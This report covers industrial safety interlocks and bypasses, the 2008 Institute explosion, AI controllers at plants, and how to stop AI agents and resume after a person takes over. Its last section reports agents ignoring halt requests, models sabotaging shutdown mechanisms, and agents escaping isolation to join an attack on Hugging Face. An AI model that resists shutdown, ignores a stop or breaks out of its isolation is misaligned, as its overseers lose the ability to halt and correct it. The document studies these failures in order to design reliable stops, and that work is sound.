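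The risk that a bypass adds depends on how long it lasts. With the trip bypassed, the vessel's expected burst frequency rises from 0.000001 to 0.0001 a year. An eight-hour bypass therefore adds about 9% of a normal year's risk, while a bypass that somebody forgets for a month adds more than eight times a normal year's risk. These figures assume that the control loop is no more likely to fail during the bypass than at any other time. If an eight-hour bypass coincides with a start-up, and faults are then 100 times as likely, it adds about nine times a normal year's risk.

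The rules on bypasses are scattered through the standard.

| Matter | Rule | Edition and clause |
|---|---|---|
| Authorisation | Key locks or passwords must prevent unauthorised use of bypass switches | 2003, 11.7.1.3 |
| Time limit | After a dangerous fault in a part with no backup, staff must repair it within the time the reliability calculation assumed, or the plant must take a specified action to reach or keep a safe state | 2003, 11.3.2 |
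| Alarm | Designers must provide for testing and maintenance, for example with an alarm during a bypass; the operator's display may also show the bypass | 2003, 11.2.5 and 11.7.1.4 |
| Compensating measures | Procedures must state the extra precautions to take during a bypass | 2003, 16.2.2; definition in 2016, 3.2.7 |
| Restoration | The specification must say how staff clear a bypass, and they must return every bypass to normal after validating the system, before the hazards are present | 2003, 10.3.1 and 15.2.8 |

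The time limit in that table applies to detected faults, so it doesn't directly cover a planned bypass for a test. E2G recommends a maximum duration for every bypass, after which staff must escalate it, and a procedure that names who can authorise one. According to E2G, functions left in bypass indefinitely are one of the most common problems found in safety audits.

Compensating measures are hard to get right. During a two-hour sensor test, the plant might post somebody beside a local pressure gauge with a radio and orders to stop the feed at 7.5 bar. Clause 11.7.2.2 of the 2003 edition says that bypasses should not disable alarms or manual shutdown, so that person should still be able to stop the feed. But if they would miss the danger 1 time in 10, they are ten times as likely to fail as a trip that fails 1 time in 100. For detected faults, clause 11.3.2 requires compensating measures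 to reduce the risk at least as much as the working safety system would. To get closer to that level of protection, the plant might also lower the operating pressure and postpone any start-up until the test is over.

A password is also weaker than authorisation because it shows only that somebody logged in, not that anyone with the right knowledge considered this particular bypass.

### The explosion at Institute, West Virginia

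On 28 August 2008, a pressure vessel exploded at a Bayer CropScience pesticide plant in Institute, West Virginia, and killed two workers. According to the U.S. Chemical Safety Board's *Pesticide Chemical Runaway Reaction Pressure Vessel Explosion* (2011), staff had bypassed interlocks on the vessel's feed valve while restarting the unit with a new control system.

The vessel, called the residue treater, held 4,500 gallons (about 17,000 litres). It destroyed leftover methomyl, an insecticide, so that the plant could burn the waste solvent as fuel. Methomyl gives off heat and gas as it breaks down. The safe method was to fill the treater about 30% full with clean solvent, circulate the solvent and heat it to 135 °C before feeding in the waste. The methomyl then broke down about as fast as it arrived, whereas in a cold vessel it could build up and later react all at once.

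Three permissives enforced part of this sequence. The feed valve was supposed to stay closed until the contents were hot enough, the pressure was below its limit and the solvent was circulating. The temperature and pressure conditions counted as safety interlocks, and bypassing them was meant to require a password that the control-room operators didn't have.

More than one operator told investigators that the heater could reach only about 130 °C. Some operators therefore bypassed the temperature interlock when the solvent was within 5 to 10 degrees of the required temperature, opened the feed valve by hand, and let the methomyl's own heat supply the last few degrees. Supervisors commonly left themselves logged in during start-ups so that operators could bypass troublesome protections. On this occasion, the programmers had also left the circulation interlock bypassed.

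The bypass was meant to work around a heater that fell about 5 degrees short, but it removed the check at every temperature. Repairing the heater would have been the best remedy. If engineers had reviewed the chemistry and found 125 °C acceptable, they could have lowered the limit instead, and the interlock would still have blocked the feed to a cold vessel.

At about 4 a.m., an operator opened the feed valve to a nearly empty treater that nobody had filled with solvent or heated. The waste also contained up to 40% methomyl instead of the usual 22% or so, because equipment faults upstream had upset the solvent mixture and methomyl that should have formed crystals stayed dissolved. Laboratory tests of upstream samples showed the excess, but the staff were struggling with other faults and did not review the results. The night shift didn't tell the day shift that the treater was filling.

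The circulation pump started at 6:14 p.m., with the contents at 60 to 65 °C. From 6:38 the temperature rose by about 0.6 degrees a minute. The operator took this to mean the heater was working, but a closed valve was blocking its steam and the heat came from the reaction.

The high-pressure alarm sounded at about 10:25 p.m. The operator suspected a blocked vent, a familiar fault on the old vessel, and sent two colleagues to look. He also switched the treater to full cooling. The treater exploded at 10:33. One of the two men died at the scene and the other 41 days later. The fire burned for more than four hours, and officials advised more than 40,000 people to shelter indoors.

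Nobody had bypassed the treater's relief system, but its designers had sized it on the assumption that the interlocks and laboratory sampling would keep the methomyl dilute. It could handle a fire around the vessel only if the contents were less than 2% methomyl, and investigators estimated that they were at least 40%. Bypassing the interlocks had therefore defeated the relief system as well. An analysis that multiplied the two layers' failure probabilities would have wrongly treated them as independent.

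Bayer's hazard analysis team assumed in 2005 that the interlocks would work in every mode of operation. The team noted that the unit had no separate safety instrumented system and that operators could make unauthorised changes to the control program, but it did not recommend better access control. In 1993, under a previous owner, an explosion in the same unit had killed a worker, and investigators had recommended revising the rules for bypassing interlocks, including during start-up.

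Accounts differ on whether managers knew that some operators bypassed the interlocks. The U.S. Chemical Safety Board found that they did not. A statement quoted in ISHN, a safety trade magazine, says that earlier bypasses took place "with managers' knowledge". On either account, the supervisors' open log-ins were harmful because they let anybody at the console make a decision that needed engineering approval.

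### What an interlock needs

Engineers have to identify a hazard before they can design an interlock for it. The vessel's pressure trip will not respond to a corroded pipe that leaks at 6 bar. Clause 8.2.1 of the 2003 edition requires the hazard assessment to consider start-up, shutdown and maintenance as well as normal running. At Institute, the assessment team had considered a runaway reaction, but not a start-up with the interlocks off.

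The dangerous condition also has to be measurable soon enough to act on. The most important quantity at Institute was the concentration of methomyl in the feed, but the pipework had no sampling point, and a laboratory result took more than an hour. The interlocks used temperature and circulation instead. These are good substitutes while the feed is at its usual concentration, but a thermometer can't detect that the feed is twice as concentrated as it should be.

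Finally, the trip needs a known safe state that the plant can still reach. For the gas vessel, closing the feed is enough. Closing the treater's feed would have been enough early in the morning, but by late evening the vessel already held the material that would destroy it. The U.S. Chemical Safety Board and Bayer both concluded that the cooler could not have stopped the reaction even with full circulation.

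A note to clause 3.2.66 of the 2003 edition recognises that some processes are safe only under continuous control. Clause 10.3.1 also requires designers to look for individually safe states that are dangerous when they occur together, such as several vessels venting to the same flare.

Given those conditions, a trip, like the pump's selector, works the same way whatever the controller is, but the risk calculation depends on the controller. If a new controller drives the pressure past the alarm ten times a year instead of once in ten years, the same layers will allow a burst every 10,000 years instead of every million. A note to clause 17.1 of the 2003 edition therefore advises plants to check whether a change to the ordinary control system affects how often the safety system has to act. Engineers can make that check for a fixed controller whenever somebody proposes a modification. If a controller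 changes its own behaviour, the estimate can go out of date without any such proposal, so the plant has to keep counting how often the trip acts.

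## Fixed programs and learned controllers in industry

The pressure trip on the gas vessel is easy to approve because its program is short and nobody may change it without permission. Safety standards and vehicle regulations contain detailed rules to keep programs short and restrict changes to them. Some plants now run on controllers that engineers trained rather than programmed, and their operators can still switch them off and keep the plant running. Comparing the two kinds of controller helps show which parts of a handoff depend on understanding the controller.

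### Languages that limit what a program can do

IEC 61511, the standard for the separate safety systems that shut a plant down, sorts programming languages by how much freedom they give the engineer. Clause 3.2.81.1 of the 2003 edition, which the Bureau of Indian Standards reprinted, gives the definitions.

| Class | What the engineer can do | Example on the gas vessel |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed program language | Adjust a few parameters | Set the range of a pressure sensor |
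| Limited variability language | Combine ready-made functions from a library | Draw a diagram in which two high readings out of three close the shut-off valve |
| Full variability language | Write almost any program, in C or Java for example | Write the built-in software that runs the diagram |

Limited variability languages are meant for people who know process plants, not for programmers. One of them, the ladder diagram, looks like a drawing of relay wiring, so an electrician who can follow the circuit of a hand-off-auto switch can follow a trip written as a ladder diagram. IEC 61511's software rules cover fixed and limited variability languages. Safety software developed in a full variability language has to follow IEC 61508-3 instead.

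A program built from a few simple functions can also be small enough to test completely. Suppose the trip has three sensors that each read above or below 8 bar, plus an emergency stop, a reset button and a memory of whether it has already tripped. Each of these six has two states, which gives 64 combinations that a technician could check in an afternoon.

A trained neural network doesn't fit this scheme well. Its behaviour comes from numbers set during training, which resembles the fixed class, but there may be millions of them instead of a few. Even if the code that runs the network is short, a reviewer could approve every line and still be unable to say what the controller will do.

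### Raising a trip limit by half a bar

Suppose the vessel's trip keeps shutting the plant down needlessly, and an engineer proposes raising its limit from 8 to 8.5 bar. Clause 17 of the 2003 edition requires the engineer to identify the hazards the change may affect and analyse its effect on safety. If the pressure rises by 0.2 bar a second and the shut-off valve takes five seconds to close, the pressure will peak at 9.5 bar instead of 9. This halves the margin below the relief valve, which opens at 10 bar. Because the change affects safety, the engineer must return to the earliest design stage it affects and redo the work from there.

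Under a procedure engineers call management of change, nobody may start work on changing a limit without authorisation. The plant must then keep a record of the reason for the change, the approvals, and tests showing that the new limit works and that the rest of the system still works.

Clause 16.3.1.6 also requires a full proof test, from sensor to valve, for any change to the logic, unless a suitable review supports a partial test. Staff must also periodically inspect the system for unauthorised modifications.

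Clause 16.2.6 requires the plant to analyse any difference between the safety system's expected and actual behaviour. This is harder for a learned controller than for the trip, which should close the valve at 8 bar. When a trained controller opens a valve further than an operator would have, there may be no expected value to compare the movement with, and it could be a fault or an improvement.

All these rules apply to the safety system. The ordinary controller that holds the vessel at 6 bar does not have to meet them, as long as engineers credit it with little protection. The same plant can therefore have both a learned controller and a strictly managed trip.

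### The software number on an approved car

A carmaker can change how a car steers by sending it new software, without changing any part an inspector could see. United Nations Regulation No 171, on driver assistance, addresses this by giving the approved software an identification number, the R171SWIN. If the number isn't stored in the car, the manufacturer must declare which software versions belong to which approval.

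If a software change alters a unit's function in a way relevant to the regulation, the unit's identification must change. This would apply to an update that lowers the steering force needed to override lane keeping, but not to a fix for the radio. The manufacturer must notify the approval authority of every modification to the vehicle type. The authority can then extend the existing approval, ask for more tests or require a new approval.

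The number only identifies the software in the car. To learn what the software does, the authority relies on documents in which the manufacturer lists every input and output, explains how each input affects the system and states the range of each output. Tests can't cover everything, so where the regulation uses the words "shall be designed to", the authority has to examine the design as well as the test results. Manufacturers must keep monitoring the system on the road and report at least once a year.

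A network that recognises lane markings could therefore be frozen and given a version number, even if nobody can interpret the rules it has learned. A controller that retrained itself every night would suit the approval process less well, because after one night its software would no longer be the version the authority approved.

### Google's cooling controller

In 2016 Google and its AI laboratory DeepMind built a system that recommended settings for cooling Google's data centres. Operators found that the recommendations took too much effort to carry out, so the engineers let the system make the changes itself. *Safety-first AI for autonomous data centre cooling and industrial control* (Gamble and Gao, 2018) describes how the new system works. Every five minutes, software in the cloud takes readings from thousands of sensors, and neural networks predict how different actions would affect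 energy use. The software picks the most efficient actions that satisfy its safety limits and sends them to the data centre, where the local control system checks them against its own limits before carrying them out.

Operators can leave AI mode at any time, and the on-site rules that previously ran the cooling then take over. The system also leaves AI mode automatically, switching to a neutral state, if it breaks a safety limit. Gamble and Gao say that the transfer is smooth but don't explain how it works or list the commands.

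Luo, Paduraru and colleagues (2022), in *Controlling Commercial Cooling Systems Using Reinforcement Learning*, later tested a similar algorithm at a university and at a building with shops and flats. In reinforcement learning, a controller improves by trying actions and receiving a score, here based on energy use. At one site, the controller could issue twelve commands: five temperatures, a water flow, a pressure, and the numbers of chillers, cooling towers and pumps to run. Each had a permitted range, such as 40 to 52 °F for the water leaving a chiller.

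The program considered up to 100,000 combinations of settings at a time. It discarded any that broke one of 59 limits on the commands, then used ten neural networks to predict energy use and 24 measured quantities, such as water temperatures, over the next 15 minutes. The networks' disagreement served as a measure of uncertainty. A combination survived only if, for each upper limit:

average prediction + spread of predictions ≤ limit

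With a limit of 45 °F, an average prediction of 44.2 would pass if the spread was 0.5 but fail if it was 1. Of the combinations that passed, the program usually chose the one with the lowest predicted energy use, again with a penalty for uncertainty. About one time in 20, it picked a promising but less certain combination to learn from it, or roughly 14 experiments a day.

Luo and colleagues could guarantee that no command would break its limit, because the program can compare the two directly. They could not guarantee the same for water temperatures, because enforcing those limits depends on a prediction.

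Nobody could have read this controller the way an electrician reads a ladder diagram, because the published dimensions imply about 8 million learned numbers and the engineers retrained the networks every day. Nobody could have tested every case either. Even if each of the controller's 50 measurements could only be high or low, there would be about a million billion combinations, compared with 64 for the trip.

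Luo and colleagues instead tested the networks on predictions with known answers. For example, running two chillers when one would do should increase the predicted energy use. Early versions gave the same prediction either way because they had learned to ignore the commands. The usual measure of prediction error had not revealed this. The engineers eventually checked a few dozen such relationships, and the combined score became the main factor in deciding whether to use a new model. These checks can find a serious fault without explaining the rest of the controller's behaviour.

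The engineers also used hand-written rules instead of the networks to set the number of chillers, because a chiller could switch on or off at most once every two hours and the model predicted only 15 minutes ahead.

The building's rule-based system controlled the equipment by default. The equipment accepted the AI's commands only after an operator turned on a switch. Control returned to the rule-based system if the AI broke a limit by more than a set tolerance, or if no combination of settings passed the checks. Either company could also turn the AI off by hand, and an operator then had to turn it back on, much as someone has to reset a trip.

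No one had to correct the networks' internal state at the handoffs. The program searched for new settings within a limited step of the previous ones, so if it started from the rule-based system's last settings, its first command had to be close to them. A controller that calculates only changes in its output avoids jumps for the same reason. The cooling system itself took longer to settle. In the trials, the AI and the rule-based system alternated daily, and Luo and colleagues excluded the first two hours after every handoff so that the previous controller's effects would not distort the results.

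One of the AI's discoveries shows the risk of checking only commands. A sensor inside a chiller read 2 °F higher than the sensor on the main supply pipe, where the water was not supposed to exceed 45 °F. The AI learned to set the chiller to 47 °F, which produced water at 45 °F in the main pipe. But if a technician then corrected the chiller's sensor, the same setting would produce water at 47 °F. The command would still be within its permitted range, so catching the problem would require a separate check on the temperature in the main pipe.

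How Google uses its own controller today is less clear. Data Centre Magazine (2026) still describes it in the present tense, but mainly repeats results from the project that began in 2016.

### Two valves at a chemical plant

At a plant in Yokkaichi, Japan, owned by JSR and later by ENEOS Materials, a distillation column purifies butadiene, an ingredient of synthetic rubber. Operators used to adjust two of its valves by hand about every 15 minutes to keep the liquid level steady while using as much waste heat as possible. Neither PID control nor more advanced conventional methods had managed to do both. Yokogawa (2022), which supplied the plant's control system, reports that a reinforcement-learning controller ran the column for 35 days in January and February 2022.

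This controller set the valve positions directly, whereas the cooling AI mostly set targets for other controllers. Engineers trained it on a simulator and compared its decisions with past and live plant data. Operators then spent six months reviewing its suggestions and typing the ones they accepted into the control system themselves. Control Global's *How ENEOS put reinforcement learning in control of a chemical plant*, an article sponsored by Yokogawa, describes this trial. When the AI took over the valves, rule-based limits restricted it, and the plant's existing alarms and interlocks stayed on.

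Operators at Yokkaichi could stop the AI and return to the normal control system. That system had never been able to manage these two valves, so returning to it presumably meant that an operator who still knew how had to start adjusting them again. In a data centre, the same step would hand the cooling to rules that could run it unaided.

The AI had a simple off button, but it was hard to know when to press it. In Yokogawa's *"A world's first" is now routine*, the plant's staff recall that operators telephoned several times during the 35 days to ask whether they could stop the AI. It was moving the valves in ways they had not thought of. Nobody took over, and the product met its specification throughout. Yokogawa advertises the controller's operation as "explainable", and according to Control Global the engineers retrained it when they found its behaviour hard to explain. The phone calls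 suggest that operators at the console did not always have an explanation.

Yokogawa's accounts also differ on whether the controller stayed the same. Yokogawa (2023) announced that the plant had formally adopted the AI after almost a year of testing, and said that the same model could stay in use after the plant was modified during a maintenance shutdown. According to the later interview, a new, more stable version started in April 2022, after a shutdown. The two statements may refer to different events. A published version number, like the one for a car's software, would show whether the controller changed. At the time of the interview, the staff were also building another model, and planned to go back to the current one if the new one didn't work.

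By 2026 the controller had been in routine use for more than four years. Yokogawa has since installed several coordinated controllers of the same type at Aramco's Fadhili gas plant in Saudi Arabia, where they control the removal of acid gases from natural gas (Yokogawa, 2025). They too work through the plant's existing control system and its safety functions.

The savings claimed for these systems are hard to compare because each had a different baseline.

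| Site | Claimed saving | Compared with |
|---|---|---|
| Google data centres | About 30% less energy per unit of cooling | Performance before AI control |
| University and commercial building | 9% and 13% less energy | Rule-based control on alternate days |
| Yokkaichi column | 40% less steam and related CO₂ | Operators adjusting the valves by hand |
| Fadhili gas plant | 10–15% less steam and amine (the liquid that absorbs the acid gases), about 5% less power | Not stated; evaluation still under way in October 2025 |

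The 9% and 13% figures come from the best test. Luo and colleagues compared hours with similar weather and demand, and engineers had improved the rule-based system before the trial. The other results are company announcements without a comparable control group, though a controller that a plant keeps for four years is probably useful.

### How much the operators needed to understand

An operator at any of these sites could take control away from the AI without understanding it. The local system could reject an out-of-range setting without reproducing the AI's calculation, and the interlocks at Yokkaichi used the plant's own measurements. The controllers were hard to inspect, but engineers could inspect the equipment around them. Depending on the site, the AI could command two valves or a dozen settings. Engineers had written down the limits, and there was a known way to run the plant without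 the AI.

Writing down the limits was hard even with twelve commands. The building managers had never had to express their knowledge as formulas, and the 83 limits that they and the engineers agreed on sometimes conflicted, leaving the AI with no permitted action. Some limits were so tight that the rule-based system broke them too. Twelve commands form 66 pairs that might interact badly, and 100 would form 4,950. The success of these projects is therefore weak evidence about a controller with hundreds of possible actions, especially as ENEOS deliberately chose a small, well-understood problem.

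Understanding the controller matters more for judging how often it will fail. Yoshiro Sakura, the ENEOS manager quoted by Control Global, says that the model has caused no problems in over four years. If failures happen at random at a constant rate, the chance of seeing none in four years is:

chance = e^(−4 × failures per year)

At 0.75 failures a year, this chance is still about 5%. Four years without a failure are strong evidence that the controller doesn't fail every year, but weak evidence that it fails only once every ten years, the rate assumed in the risk calculation for the gas vessel. Supporting that rate equally well would take about 30 years without a failure. Each new version of the model could also have a different failure rate, so earlier versions' years of good service may not count in full towards it.

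If a simple fixed controller has a short operating record, engineers can compensate by reading its program and examining its parts. They have to be more pessimistic about a learned controller and rely more on the protections around it. Sakura said the AI model was never the only safety barrier.

### Rules for controllers that change

Under the EU's new Machinery Regulation, 2023/1230, a controller's ability to change is a reason for extra scrutiny. The regulation replaces the older Machinery Directive on 20 January 2027, according to a note from the Northern Ireland Assembly. According to IoT M2M Council's *EU Agrees Embedded Tech Regulatory Changes*, a third party must assess any safety component whose behaviour is fully or partially "self-evolving" because of machine learning, so the manufacturer can't certify it alone.

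This rule concerns whether a controller is fixed more than whether anyone can inspect it. Nemko Digital's *EU Machinery Regulation* summarises the rule as covering any machine in which AI performs a safety function, but its description of the two new categories refers to self-evolving behaviour. It is less clear how the rule applies to a network that engineers train once and then freeze. The model at Yokkaichi would probably not count as a safety component, because the interlocks perform the safety function.

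The European Union's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), in force since 27 July, changed how these rules fit with the EU's AI Act. A vision system that detects people near a machine, an example from EUROGIP's *Machinery Regulation 2023/1230*, could have fallen under both laws. To avoid this overlap, the Omnibus moved machinery to a different section of the AI Act's Annex I, as *What the Omnibus changed outside the AI Act* explains. The AI safety requirements for machines will now come through machinery law, and self-evolving safety components still need third-party assessment.

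ISO/IEC TR 5469, a 2024 technical report on functional safety and AI, addresses the same question. It distinguishes AI that performs a safety function from conventional safety functions that protect equipment run by AI. Yokkaichi uses the second arrangement. The report offers guidance rather than requirements, and ISO and IEC planned a technical specification, TS 22440, to succeed it.

The most direct advice for plant operators is in *Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology*, which CISA, the US cybersecurity agency, published with eight partner agencies in December 2025. This non-binding guidance covers machine learning, language models and AI agents. It places predictive models mainly in the plant's control and monitoring systems and language models mainly in business systems, where they might work on data exported from the plant.

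CISA warns that a model can become less accurate when a production process changes, even if nobody has changed the model. When a plant replaces a pump, for example, its management of change therefore has to include checking whether the learned controller still suits the process, just as it includes checking the process whenever the plant installs a new model.

The guidance also warns that operators may lose the skill to run equipment without AI, which matters most where manual control is the fallback. At Yokkaichi, operators running the process manually adjusted two valves every 15 minutes, making nearly 100 decisions a day. An operator hired since 2022 may have made very few of these decisions. The plant would have to schedule regular practice if it wanted to rely on operators to take over when they stop the AI.

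## Stopping an AI agent and resuming after a person takes over

When the operators at Yokkaichi stop the AI, they have two valves to control themselves. The web shop's pricing pipeline is harder to stop because its parts run in different places. The language model runs on its provider's servers, the harness runs on a server the shop rents, and the catalogue software stores the prices. Any of these can keep running after another has stopped. Restarting is also difficult because the pipeline may have saved a plan that conflicts with prices the owner has since set by hand.

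### Where a stop can act

*The Law of Stop* (Perez, 2026), a legal study of how societies halt dangerous machines, describes six places where someone can interrupt a running AI agent. Interrupting it at any one of them stops only part of the system.

| Where the stop acts | Who usually controls it | What can carry on |
|---|---|---|
| The model's output | Model provider | Tool calls the model has already issued |
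| The interface to a tool | The shop | The harness, which may retry or use another tool |
| The harness's server | The shop or its cloud company | The model, and the harness if it starts again elsewhere |
| The model's servers | Model provider | The harness, with tool calls already issued |
| The processors underneath | Chip maker or regulator | Chips already in use, because export controls cover only buying them |
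| The power supply | Utility or data centre | Effects on other systems; the cut may also damage the logs |

None of these stops undoes what the agent has already done elsewhere. If it has emailed 5,000 customers to say that kettles now cost €28, cutting the power to a data centre will not recall those emails.

A harness may treat a deliberate stop at the model's servers as an ordinary outage. When Joshi made a test provider answer every request with an overload error, the harness sent 18 requests over more than four minutes before giving up. If the provider had recovered in the third minute, the agent would have resumed work without anyone deciding it should. Some harnesses also switch to a backup model, possibly from another company, when the first is unavailable. In June 2026 Anthropic withdrew two models from all users after a US government order barred foreign nationals from using them.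 A pricing pipeline with a backup could have kept running that day on a different model.

An operator might also stop a group of agents by cutting off the channel they use to communicate. Perez describes a test in July 2026 in which about 1,200 OpenAI agents exchanged messages through a shared store of software, although the company had meant to isolate them from one another. They reached the open internet, and about 700 joined an attack on Hugging Face, which hosts AI models. Hugging Face stopped the intrusion into its own systems without knowing where it came from, but it had no means of switching the agents off. OpenAI traced the intrusion to its agents four days later.

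The harness needs a credential, such as a password or digital key, to carry out a model's request for a price change. As Perez points out, revoking that credential blocks the change whatever the model produces, much as turning a pump's selector to Off stops the pump whatever its controller calculates.

Someone has to build that kind of stop before anyone needs it. Perez used two language models to classify 1,213 reported incidents of harm from AI. In 35 incidents involving autonomous systems, a stop was possible but absent, and in 30 of those the missing piece was technical rather than legal. This is weak evidence about pipelines like the shop's, because only six of the 30 involved software agents and most of the others involved vehicles or robots.

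### Asking the agent or revoking its access

Suppose a supplier sends a new price list, and the shop's pipeline starts updating 200 prices at about one a second. By the time the owner notices that the cost agent read the wrong column, the price agent has changed 80 prices.

The owner could type "stop changing prices", and the harness would add this message to its next request to the model. The model could ignore the message and keep changing prices, but if it complies, it can also tidy up, for instance by listing the 80 products it has already changed.

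Alternatively, the owner could disable the account that the price agent uses to write to the catalogue. The 81st write would then fail. But the agent would keep running, and it might retry, give up or look for another way to change prices. If it can create discount codes through a second account, it can still change what customers pay. The chemical plant in Petrolia had the same weakness, since stopping the pump on one power supply left the other pump running.

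Disabling the agent's account does not correct the 80 wrong prices, and it may not cancel changes that the catalogue has accepted for later. If the agent scheduled a weekend price on Thursday, the catalogue may apply it on Saturday without using the account again.

The block may also take effect late, because some services issue a temporary pass that works until it expires. If the price agent's pass has ten minutes left, the agent can still finish the other 120 prices, which takes two minutes. The owner also needs a separate account, because disabling a shared one would lock them out when they have 80 prices to correct.

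It makes sense to disable the account first and then message the agent. Disabling the account protects the remaining prices, and the message may produce a useful list of the prices the agent changed. The owner should still compare that list with the catalogue's change log.

### How often agents stop when asked

Munirathinam (2026), in *Will the Agent Recuse, and Will It Stop?*, measured how often agents comply with a request to stop. The agents had the harmless job of checking a server's disk space, memory and load and writing a summary. After the first or second command, a notice said that the operation had been halted and told the agent to issue no further commands. The notice came at the end of a command's output in half the trials and as a message in the conversation in the other half.

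The first agents used OpenAI's GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini, which newer models have since superseded. None of them stopped in 40 trials. After the stop message, they ran about 2.5 more commands on average, roughly the rest of the job. They acknowledged the message in all 20 trials that put it in the conversation, but in none of the 20 that put it in command output. So an agent's acknowledgement of a stop request is not evidence that it has stopped.

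An agent has some reason to ignore a halt that appears in command output, because an attacker can also plant text there and developers generally want agents to disregard instructions from such places. The result for halts in conversation messages is harder to excuse.

Munirathinam then repeated the test with command output on both GPT-4o-mini and Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash. Another test gave six models a simulated task. In half of its halt trials, ordinary code in the harness searched every tool result for the halt marker and ended the run when it found one.

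| Test | Runs that stopped |
|---|---|
| GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini, halt in command output | 0 of 20 |
| GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini, halt in the conversation | 0 of 20 |
| GPT-4o-mini, repeated test | 0 of 20 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash, same test | 16 of 20 |
| Six models, asked to stop | 28 of 120 |
| Same six models, harness enforces the stop | 120 of 120 |

Gemini accounted for 20 of the 28 stops in the six-model test. The other five models, including the newer Claude Sonnet 5, stopped in only 8 of 100 trials. Enforcement scored perfectly because of how the code works, so the score mainly confirms that the code ran properly with the six models' tool calls. Enforcement also caused no false stops in 60 trials without a halt.

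This kind of enforcement has limits. Anyone who can put the marker into a tool result can stop the agent. The code also acts only when a tool returns its result, so it would not interrupt a running command.

Agents complied more often before they had started work. When a login notice prohibited automated access, four models complied in 66 of 80 trials. A fifth, Llama-3.3-70B, mostly failed to attempt the task. For the shop, this suggests that a notice such as "no automated price changes today" is more likely to work if the agent sees it before starting a job than during one.

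Perez cites an experiment in which certain models sabotaged a shutdown mechanism in up to 97% of runs to finish a task. Moving the instruction to allow shutdown into the system prompt, which holds the developer's standing instructions, made most models more likely to resist. A separate test with more realistic situations found a resistance rate of about 16%. Perez takes these experiments as proof that models can resist shutdown, not that they commonly do. Even the lower rate is too high for a shop to rely only on asking a model to stop.

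### What a Stop button has to guarantee

A Stop button in the harness can fail even when the model does nothing wrong. Joshi sets out what should happen once the harness accepts a stop:

- The harness starts no new tool calls and sends no new requests to the model.
- It withdraws any open request for a person's approval.
- Helper agents stop as well, and the record names who stopped them.
- The harness later gives the model only true information about the stop.
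- The program runs its closing tasks and exits with the correct code.

The rule on approvals prevents a late click from restarting the work. If the owner presses Stop while a request to raise the kettle's price to €35 is on screen, clicking the leftover Allow button must not change the price. The rule on true information also forbids the harness from closing the request by recording a refusal, because the model would later receive the false information that the owner rejected €35.

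Joshi tested Crewroom, the author's own harness. An agent started a 30-second command, and four seconds later Joshi pressed Ctrl-C, the usual keyboard shortcut for stopping a program. Crewroom immediately reported the command as "aborted before completion", but in all three trials the command ran to the end and had its full effect. Crewroom exited only after about 30 seconds, with the exit code that normally means success. The stop did prevent Crewroom from sending new requests to the model.

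The equivalent in the shop would be a screen that shows "aborted" while a script is still changing prices. The owner might correct the kettle's price by hand, and the script would overwrite it ten seconds later. The owner would have little reason to suspect the script, because the record would show that it had already stopped.

Killing Crewroom worked better than Ctrl-C. The command also stopped in all three trials, and after the restart the harness correctly reported the outcome to the model as unknown. A time limit failed in much the same way as Ctrl-C, though Joshi tried it only once. Crewroom reported that a command had timed out after three seconds, but the command ran to completion and held up the agent for 45 seconds. In 15 of 88 runs, processes started by tools were still running one second after Crewroom had exited.

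One remedy is to put a command and everything it starts into a single group that the operating system can kill together. The harness can then confirm that no process is left before it reports a stop. This works only on the harness's own machine. If the command sent the catalogue a request to update 200 prices, the catalogue may keep working through the list after the command is killed.

Joshi also scored Crewroom against a 30-item checklist that covers retries, permissions and costs as well as stops. Eleven items held, 14 did not and 5 went untested. Joshi wrote the harness, the checklist and the scoring rule, and was the only scorer. One counterexample was enough to fail an item. The totals are therefore of little use for comparing Crewroom with other harnesses, but the failed stop is believable because builders have little reason to invent faults in their own products. Crewroom had 1,126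 test files, so even a harness with many tests can have this fault.

People stop agents often enough for these faults to matter. Logs of one person's use of Crewroom over about three weeks contain 320 completed turns (a turn is the work that follows one message) and 40 that the person stopped.

### Actions already under way

If the harness sends a new price and loses its connection before the catalogue replies, its records don't show whether the price has changed. Stopping the agent at that moment leaves the owner with the same uncertainty.

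Feng and colleagues point out that an interrupted agent might abort at once, finish its current step or roll back what it has done. Suppose each update writes a price to the catalogue and then changes the matching advert. Aborting between the two could leave a kettle at €35 in the catalogue and €30 in its advert. Finishing the step keeps the two prices consistent but publishes one more wrong price. Rolling back restores both if the harness saved the old values. Developers need to choose in advance how to stop each kind of step, just as engineers decide which valves should close when a plant trips. The EU AI Act requires the stop button on a high-risk system to bring it to a halt "in a safe state", but according to Perez the Act doesn't define that state or explain how to reach it.

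Rolling back can also erase a person's work. If the agent raised the kettle's price from €30 to €35 and the owner then set it to €32, restoring the saved €30 would undo the owner's correction. The harness should restore an old price only where the current price is still the one the agent wrote. Even then, it can't undo orders customers placed in the meantime.

The owner doesn't always need to stop the agent completely. The harness could limit the price agent to one change a minute while the owner looks into an odd price, then hold all changes if the price turns out to be wrong. If the agent tries other ways to make changes, the owner can disable its accounts, and shut down the whole pipeline as a last resort. These controls have to be in code and accounts that no tool call can alter. Asking the agent to slow down is not a substitute, since a notice asking agents to do so in Munirathinam's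 experiment made no measurable difference to the number of commands they ran.

The person who runs the catalogue should also be able to restore its prices without the pipeline. Otherwise, stopping the harness removes the only tool for repairing the damage.

### Checkpoints and actions that run twice

To resume after a stop or a crash, a harness needs a checkpoint, a saved record it can continue from. Joshi's rule is to log every call that has an outside effect before running it, and to save each result before showing it to anyone. If the harness logged a price change only after making it, a crash between the two steps would leave no record of the call in the log. Under Joshi's rule, the log is a reasonable guide to what to do next.

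| What the log contains | What probably happened | What to do on resuming |
|---|---|---|
| The call and its result | The call finished | Do not repeat it |
| The call but no result | Unknown | Check before repeating it |
| Neither | The call never started | Run it if the owner still wants it |

Crewroom follows this rule. It still marks some calls that never started as unknown, but this cautious error leads only to an unnecessary check. Some other harnesses do not continue until a person has resolved the unknown outcome.

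Checking is not always conclusive. Suppose the harness crashed while changing the kettle's price from €30 to €35, and it now reads the price as €30. The change may have failed, it may still be pending, or it may have succeeded before the owner changed the price back. A catalogue log that records who made each change would show whether the owner had changed it back.

Resuming from the wrong place can also repeat an action. For example, a step might order 50 kettles, ask the owner to approve a new price and then write that price. If the harness saves a checkpoint only at the start of each step, it may have to rerun the whole step after the owner answers, which would send the supplier a second order for 50 kettles. The developer could prevent this by putting the order in a separate step with a checkpoint after it. A safer method is to give the order a unique number and have the supplier's system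 ignore any repeat, which also prevents a duplicate if the harness crashes just after sending the order.

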